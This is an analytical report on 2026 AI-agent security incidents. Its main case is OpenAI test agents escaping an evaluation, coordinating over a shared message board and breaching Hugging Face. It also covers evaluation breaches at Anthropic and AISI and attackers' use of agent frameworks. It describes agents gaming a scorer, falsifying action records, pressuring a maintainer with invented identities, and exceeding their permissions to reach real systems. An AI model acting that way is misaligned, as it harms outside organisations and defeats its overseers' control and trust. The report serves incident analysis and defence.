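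## Misaligned agents in 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and smaller incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Both companies published timelines, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, so there is unusually detailed evidence of how quickly a large group of misaligned agents can act.

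The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

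### Warning signs from May onward

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to training runs in the spring. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal service that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

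On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Responders only then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the message board was.

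Some OpenAI staff had therefore seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but they didn't treat it as a reason to stop. The agents' speed had little to do with this delay.

### From the first messages to attribution

The times in the table are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's report.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, a day after the tests resume |
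| 8 July, evening | An agent starts the main message board |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered from logs |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working credentials for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a production server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once |
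| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The time between the main steps of the attack shrank. The agents took 19 hours to get from the credentials to the first disclosure of internal data, and another 11.5 hours to run a command. They then gained full control of a server in 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the company Intelliway. The later steps may have been easier, but far more agents were also working on them.

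The agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in under 13 hours. They reached that point about a day after first accessing production systems. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came almost 58 hours after that first access, so detection and containment together took more than twice as long as the agents had needed to gain administrator-level access.

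The attack took place over a weekend, which may have slowed the response. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents also rebuilt their access whenever defenders blocked a path.

The attack had already weakened considerably by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out. The agents that stopped early on 12 July included all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why they stopped, but think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face's defences therefore don't account for the whole decline, and the agents might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running.

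OpenAI took much longer to recognise its own part. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again because it had found stolen Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

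Agents were also still active inside OpenAI on the day of the alert. OpenAI's responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of a server in OpenAI's infrastructure. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. An agent's notes and stolen keys therefore remain a danger after its run ends if other agents can find them.

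### Actions per hour

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agent, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) dates them from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agent averaged 163 actions an hour over that period, or one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, which can be used to calculate hourly rates for each day.

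| Date | Recovered actions | Actions per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | Leaving the test environment and preparing |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

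On 11 July, the agents worked at about twice their average rate and carried out 44% of all recovered actions. Hundreds of agents joined the attack around noon, so the busiest hours that day probably had well over 320 actions each.

Even so, these are low rates for 700 agents. GPT-6 Astra alone averages about 770 actions an hour on short office tasks, more than twice the rate of the whole attack on its busiest day. The two counts use different units, and Hugging Face reconstructed its count from the logs of one outside computer that the agents used, so that count leaves out much of what they did elsewhere. The agents also spent much of their time reasoning, working on other projects and messaging each other.

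Ten people could match the average rate if each performed one action about every four minutes, though they would have to work in shifts to sustain it for four and a half days. The recovered actions are therefore weak evidence that the agents worked faster than a human team. A human team would have found it much harder to switch to a new plan as quickly as hundreds of agents did.

### What coordination added

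The main message board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about one every nine seconds. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

The board made one agent's discovery available to all the others almost immediately. A Hugging Face server disclosed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later credentials from the company's production systems appeared on the board. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before the discovery, and the share soon rose above 90%. Roughly 700 agents took part in total.

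Sharing also helps with the sequential steps that usually limit how much extra agents can add. A single agent made each of the main breakthroughs, but hundreds could look for the next one at the same time. Once one succeeded, the rest could start from its result.

The agents also divided the work among themselves. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of Hugging Face's systems. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disturbing each other's work, but they still duplicated effort and sometimes conflicted.

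Some agents took risks that would have made no sense if they were working alone. Coordinators asked agents with little time left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information. Several of these agents crashed or lost their runs as a result. The board also let the work continue after individual agents stopped. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which became the coordinator that sent a tenth of the assignments.

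Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results, even if it ran for a very long time. But they didn't compare the group with agents that had no board, and they found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them from their goal.

### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score on the test. ExploitGym includes tasks that nobody can complete in the intended way, because the specified weakness doesn't let an attacker in. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

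Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They didn't submit these answers, because a research paper about the test had convinced them that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The account by Wijk and colleagues seems more convincing, since the agents could already produce the answers and these investigators could read their reasoning.

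OpenAI had not switched on any such scorer. The agents could have passed by submitting their answers on the first day, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the scorer instead. Having so many agents didn't correct the mistake, because they had all read the same paper and every newcomer saw its claim repeated on the board.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Wijk and colleagues also found clear signs that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. These were small tests, and in every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person. The same ability would still be a problem for anyone who relied on such records to supervise agents.

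OpenAI believes that training encouraged this behaviour. Some training tasks were broken or lacked the tools they required, and agents that got around the restrictions sometimes received a reward for it. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to channels they improvised. In the training run it examined, agents used unauthorised channels at a fairly constant rate but shared more serious material over time.

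### Harm to Hugging Face and others

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server instances, obtained passwords and keys for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier, said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. The agents also used a computer belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and another company's user account, where they stored stolen material.

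Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. An agent proposed a change to the company's private source code, but it never took effect. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data. That depends on what counts as critical, because an attacker who wanted to do damage could have used the production credentials to do much more harm.

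The agents' goal therefore limited the harm more than their access did. They were looking for information about a test and had no reason to delete data or sell it. They also made little effort to stay hidden from Hugging Face. Wolf said his team quickly realized from the many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, that this was no ordinary human attack.

Most of the cost to Hugging Face probably came from the clean-up. The company rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. It used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, which would usually have taken people days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so it switched to an openly available model on its own computers.

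### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning. They estimate that the records cover slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the main board. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the investigators had to reconstruct when most actions happened.

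Their conclusions about motives and coordination are less certain. Most records were far too long to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other situations.

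OpenAI set the period under investigation, selected the data and could remove confidential information from the published text. The investigators say these removals did not affect their conclusions, apart from a few they mark. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording.

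The agreement did not cover several important questions, so the investigators did not examine the events of May, the later break-in at OpenAI, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They also did not assess whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of these matters.

### Smaller incidents at Anthropic and AISI

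At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The news agency Anadolu reported that the evaluations dated back to April, about three months before the disclosure, and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one case, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Calculating a breach rate would require knowing how many evaluations Anthropic had run.

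AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on practice networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
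|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was 8% overall, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is too small for precise estimates. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so they weren't 19 separate decisions to break the rules.

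In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI regards the episode as the clearest example it has seen of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI also warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

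The unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

### From test rates to ordinary use

The rates from these incidents can't be applied directly to the agents that people use at work, because a task such as filing an expense claim involves few of the same conditions. OpenAI and AISI had asked the agents to hack something, weakened their safeguards and given some of them tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. The agents at OpenAI could also work for days, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

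OpenAI has tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the instructions and control software from its coding product cut agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. It is also unclear how well the safeguards would work on an agent that hundreds of others are urging to join an attack.

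Safeguards that greatly reduce the rate of misbehavior may still leave many incidents when enough agents are running. Suppose safeguards cut the share of agents that misbehave in a demanding test from 5% to 0.05%. If a company ran a million equally demanding tasks, agents would still misbehave in about 500 of them. Agents should misbehave less often on ordinary tasks, but nobody has published a reliable rate for those.

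The incident at OpenAI also shows why a single percentage can mislead. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, perhaps one in twenty or fewer. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this, because the behaviour depended so much on what other agents were doing.

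Cheating seems common in such tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that all five leading models AISI examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of runs. AISI considers these figures a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of its cheating runs.

The companies and institutes that build and test these models run powerful agents with few safeguards as part of their ordinary work. The rates apply most directly to that work, and in these cases a test alone put outside organisations at risk.

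## What malicious operators have done with agents

Spies and thieves also use agents, and they choose their targets, whereas nobody chose Hugging Face as a target for OpenAI's agents. Most accounts of these deliberate attacks come from security companies or the developers whose models the attackers used. The accounts are more reliable about speed than about damage, because a log records when each command ran but not what a thief later did with a stolen file.

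### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not say how many agents the group used.

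Human operators chose the targets, and a planning system built around Claude divided each attack into small jobs for other instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators had misled Claude about what the work was for. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

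In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. At the midpoints of these ranges, people accounted for 4–5% of the working time. Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10–20%, perhaps because it also counts choosing targets and other preparation.

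Someone who spends six minutes on every two and a half hours of agent work could in principle supervise about 25 such jobs at once. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims carefully, which reduces the number of jobs one person can handle.

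At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic takes this as proof that no person was directing each step. But this was the combined rate of many agents working at once, and a single job still took hours. At that rate, a few thousand requests would take less than an hour.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that a few successes among dozens of attempts don't support Anthropic's claim of newly dangerous capabilities. It adds that Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to evaluate the claim fully. Anthropic reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that agents gave the attackers new skills, but fairly good evidence that a few people could run several intrusions at once.

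### Intrusions that took minutes

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An unidentified attacker broke into a program open to the internet, stole cloud credentials from it and used them to reach an internal database. The final stage, which included copying the database's contents, took 113 seconds.

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times in his log span about 69 minutes. Sysdig saw no activity from the attacker for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials. The visible activity took about 21 minutes.

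Sysdig saw the commands but not the agent that supposedly wrote them. Clark infers that an agent was involved from several signs, including a stray planning note in Chinese and guesses about the database that a prepared script would be unlikely to contain. He concedes that any one of the formatting signs could appear in a careful programmer's script, but finds the combination conclusive. The evidence is persuasive, but it doesn't show how many agents took part or how much a person directed them.

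Microsoft described an even faster case on 5 November. According to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, an agent started searching public code for credentials left there by mistake, and five minutes later it was extracting data from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. The five minutes include the search for a way in, which breakout time and similar measures leave out. The same analysis notes that one observed case can't show how quickly such attacks normally succeed.

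Amazon reported an attack that an agent completed in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The target was a decoy, a system that companies set up to attract attackers, so the attack caused no real loss. According to iXBT's *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, the decoy recorded 94 events, about one every eight seconds, with no syntax errors. An agent might need much longer on a well-defended system, or fail.

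The fast stages made up only a small part of an attack that the Russian security company Kaspersky documented from beginning to end. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarises the case, in which Chinese-speaking operators attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, explored the network for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an agent's remote-control program, the agent secured its access and examined the first computer within two minutes. It then spent about five hours mapping the network.

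A few days later, the attackers spread to other machines, collected credentials and exported a database in less than an hour. The attack took three to four days from deploying the agent to taking over administrator accounts, although the stages with published times add up to only about six hours. Even a much faster agent would have shortened the attack very little.

### Four groups with exposed files

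On 21 October 2026, CrowdStrike, a security software company, published a report on four groups that had used agents between May and August. All four had left files from their agent systems in folders anyone could open. The table combines details from kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* and Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026).

| Operator | Agents | Reported result | Human part |
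|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | One that chose the next task and one that carried it out | Breached at least 15 Argentine health organisations and stole medical records from at least one | Prepared the attack plan |
| Probably a Chinese speaker | Two systems, one with several specialised agents | Breached government bodies in two countries, out of more than 20 targets | Varied, with one system nearly autonomous |
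| Indonesian with limited training | Claude Code with 819 ready-made skills | Breached several government domains and some private companies | Sometimes had to push the model to continue |
| Russian-speaking group | Claude Code with a seven-stage plan | Stole customer data from a US software supplier and breached a government domain | Started the plan with one command |

In the Argentine case, the agent changed its approach within 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had obtained five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts, according to iXBT. A person might also have thought of the second approach, but probably wouldn't have started on it within half a minute.

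Two of the four groups broke into numerous organisations using only simple control software. CrowdStrike concluded that the budget for running the models limits such campaigns more than the difficulty of building the software does (reported in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

Exposed files are good evidence of how an attacker organised the agents, because they include the attacker's own instructions and plans. But they are a biased sample, since they come only from attackers careless enough to leave them in the open. More careful groups may be more skilful or may depend less on agents.

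### Over 200 targets in eleven days

The largest publicly reported campaign began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a spy group linked to China. The group used ARTEX, the set of agents that Storm-0940 used in the ConnectWise attack. Over eleven days, a single ARTEX control system directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence companies.

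In ARTEX, a main agent hands work to planners and workers, which record their findings in a shared store. When one approach fails, the agents try another. Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points, so a person was directing the attack without choosing each command. The published accounts don't give the total number of agents or the share of the work done by humans.

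The number of victims is much less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. But according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets had been compromised. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in the evidence. If some of that evidence came from the agents' own records, it may include false successes like those Claude reported in the GTG-1002 campaign. The true number is therefore at least nine and could be many times higher.

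Thieves have run similarly broad campaigns. Hot Air's *Chinese Hackers Are Using Chinese AI Tools Now* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes a news report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. A security researcher watched this happen over a couple of weeks and is a good source for the number of sites, but the quoted passage doesn't make clear how much of the work the agents did.

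### Command lines, APIs and screens

In almost all of these attacks, agents worked through command lines and APIs. Clicking through a graphical screen played little or no part.

| Case | Interface |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Command line and connections to security tools, with an automated browser for reconnaissance |
| Sysdig's intrusion | Command line and a cloud API |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | Mainly the command line, through Claude Code |
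| Vapor Panda | Commands sent to a program on the victim's network |
| Kaspersky's case | Commands sent to a program on the victim's network |
| Microsoft's case | Probably an API, since the target was a cloud service |
| Amazon's decoy | Probably typed commands, given the count of syntax errors |

Attackers have good reasons to run agents without a graphical interface, because the servers that hold valuable data often don't have one and agents are much faster without it. Scores on screen-based tests such as OSWorld are therefore a poor guide to how well agents can break into networks, and results from AISI's practice networks are more relevant.

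Skill at using graphical interfaces may matter more when a service's owner expects human users and tries to keep bots out. Google's threat analysts found a contractor building a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts on cloud-based phones, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). An AI system would imitate ordinary scrolling and browsing for a while before each account began posting campaign messages. The system would work through the screen to pass as a person, so speed would be a disadvantage.

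Investigators may also miss some attacks that agents carry out through a graphical interface. Security software is good at recording unusual commands and connections between computers, but an agent clicking through a stolen, logged-in browser session would leave traces much like the account owner's. The published cases are strong evidence that attackers don't need graphical computer use, but weaker evidence that they never use it.

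### The warnings of November 2026

In November, two government agencies and Google described a wider rise in these attacks. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and other groups had been using ARTEX against financial, government, technology and other organisations since at least August. On 16 November, Google's analysts reported that several groups were using open-source agents during break-ins. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September.

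CrowdStrike's counts also suggest an increase. The company saw roughly 45 attacks with agents in September and 126 in October, with a few days of October left, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a count can also rise because a company has just learned to recognise ARTEX and so finds more of it. The NCSC's warning makes a real increase more likely, since the agency sees different incidents and doesn't sell security software.

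CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports an ARTEX campaign in which attackers stole data from South Korean financial institutions. The country's financial regulator then counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial companies between 30 September and 3 November. But as Eurasia Review notes, that total covers all reported hacking, and nobody has shown that agents carried out all 40.

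In one case that Google found, an exposed server ran a system that compares a web application before and after a security patch, finds the flaw that the patch fixed and exploits it. This could happen within hours of the patch's release. The server held stolen data and notes in Russian. Google's analysts described the case as the first time they had seen attackers find and exploit weaknesses without human involvement.

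### Speed

Agents can give an attacker more speed, more reach or more skill, and the evidence for each differs. Speed is the easiest to measure. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told SiliconANGLE that a group called Vault Panda used an agent to run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. He also estimated the rates for people and for ARTEX in the table.

| Attacker | Commands or events per hour |
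|---|---|
| Person typing | Up to 40 |
| Agent on Amazon's decoy | About 440 |
| Vault Panda's agent | About 1,140 |
| ARTEX in the Vapor Panda campaign | More than 1,500 at times |

ARTEX thus issued commands almost forty times as fast as a person. Its requests came as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, so the higher command rate probably reflects several agents working in parallel or several commands in each request. The number of commands also exaggerates the difference in useful work, because an agent often sends many small commands to find out what is on a computer, while an experienced attacker may know where to look or run a prepared script.

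CrowdStrike estimates that agents often reach their goal within an hour, according to Mynavi News. That fits the shorter cases, but whole campaigns can last much longer, as the attacks on educational institutions did. In the formula for harm before containment, an agent clearly raises the number of actions per hour. How much it shortens the execution time depends on how long the attacker waits between stages.

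Breakout time is the best-known measure of how quickly intruders spread. When CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, the average was 1 hour and 58 minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 the average for criminal groups was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The company calls the average 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The 2018 figure may cover a different mix of attackers, so the long-term comparison is rough.

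AI agents can explain little of this fall, because attackers became much faster before agents were common. CrowdStrike's evidence for 2025 shows attackers using AI mostly to make deception more convincing and improve existing methods. Criminals had started to use agents, but not yet at scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions*.

Human criminals with the right access can attack as quickly as in Microsoft's five-minute case. In its report on the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group specialises in deceiving people by phone, and CrowdStrike doesn't attribute its speed to agents. Agents may, however, make it possible to repeat such an attack all night without a skilled person at the keyboard.

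### Reach

The gain from agents looks largest in reach, the number of targets an operator can attack at once. CrowdStrike, quoted in the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, judges that ARTEX probably lets one operator use more techniques against more targets than they could manually. Vapor Panda's campaign averaged about 18 organisations a day. A human team could also scan 200 organisations quickly with ordinary software, but it would need many skilled people to tailor the follow-up to each weakness.

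The cost of this reach is hard to estimate. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens. Google's analysts found underground shops selling access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the tokens would cost $140 to $35,000. A spy agency could easily afford either amount for a foreign ministry's email. For a thief who expects a few hundred dollars from each victim, only the cheapest models would be worthwhile.

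Attackers can also charge their AI use to someone else. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran AI models on victims' cloud accounts. Charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. An account's owner may notice the charges, but attackers can run many agents on the account in the meantime.

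### Skill

The Indonesian operator's case is the clearest evidence that agents can help people with little training. CrowdStrike found that the operator's work showed only limited knowledge of security, yet the agents breached government domains. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. CrowdStrike expects that within twelve months, low-skilled attackers could run campaigns on a scale that now mostly requires an organised criminal group or a state.

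That forecast may be right, but the cases don't directly measure how much agents help malicious operators, because nobody knows what the Indonesian operator would have achieved with older automated tools. The domains may also have been easy targets. Having to push the model along by hand suggests that an operator still has to recognise when an agent has stopped too early.

Agents seem to extend expert groups' reach more than their skill. GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda both relied mainly on familiar techniques, although they had state backing or close ties to a state. One exception is a campaign against universities in East Asia, which Amazon reported on 20 November, in which the attackers found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. If agents start to find such flaws routinely, even organisations that install every patch will be exposed.

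### Failed and noisy attacks

Reports of successful attacks can make agents look more reliable than they are. Some of the attacks on East Asian universities failed even after extended attempts, and only a small share of GTG-1002's targets are known victims. Many AI-written attack programs don't work. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a language for building websites. Hundreds of supposed attack programs that did nothing then appeared online, and security experts still had to check each one, which took time.

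Agents mostly succeed where somebody has neglected basic security. The NCSC found that many of the weaknesses in recent incidents were familiar, and that attackers could now exploit them faster, more persistently and more cheaply. To attack a Greek government body, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents keys from 2022 that the organisation had probably never replaced. Forgotten keys used to be a fairly small risk if no attacker had time to try them, but the risk grows when an agent can try thousands for little money.

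Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming figures. CrowdStrike's report describes an agent that exploited one weakness and copied 726 databases with nobody at the keyboard. CrowdStrike (2026) later used the case to advertise a new service that tests customers' systems by attacking them in the same way. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* draws on Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 to argue for using AI in defence. Anthropic also argues for using its own model in defence.

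This interest affects which cases companies publish and which numbers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the figures false. An agent that changes its approach in 29 seconds gets more attention than one that spends a week on a dead end. Amazon's decoys collected the working records of agents that were also attacking other organisations, and the company set a useful standard by separating what it had observed from the agents' own accounts of what they had done.

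Fast agents also tend to be conspicuous. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that their attacks can produce revealing bursts of activity. An account that normally opens ten files an hour stands out when it suddenly sends hundreds of requests. Google's analysts describe current tools as sacrificing stealth for speed and find that they leave traces in network traffic and code, but expect later tools to be harder to detect. An operator can already make an agent less conspicuous by slowing it down, though this also makes it less useful.

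## How long it takes to notice and stop the agents

A burst of requests helps defenders only if somebody acts on it in time. After detection, someone has to work out what the activity is (investigation) and choose what to shut down (decision) before staff can cut off the intruder (containment). In the last stage, repair, staff close the weakness so nobody else can use it.

### From detection to repair

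The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer group, looks for security flaws and warns the owners of affected systems. In September 2026, attackers got into its helpdesk software through two previously unknown flaws, and agents carried out the rest of the attack. According to iXBT, DIVD's team took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and 9 more hours to contain the attack. Detection took about 1% of the 28 hours. iXBT gives no source for these times, but they fit the dates DIVD has published. The attack came on 21 September, and its response team, DIVD CSIRT, opened a case the next day.

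The attack was also easy to spot. DIVD called it "loud and very very messy", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). The agents still gained full control of the helpdesk server within seconds and took some data. DIVD credits its responders and its network design, which already kept different systems apart, with stopping the agents from getting further into the network.

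Most victims take far longer than 19 minutes to notice an intruder. In cases handled by Mandiant, the median time to notice fell over about 15 years from 416 days to 11 days in 2024, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Part of the drop comes from better monitoring and part from ransomware, because attackers who demand a ransom soon reveal themselves. An alert also doesn't help much if nobody grasps its importance. Some OpenAI staff saw their agents' message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

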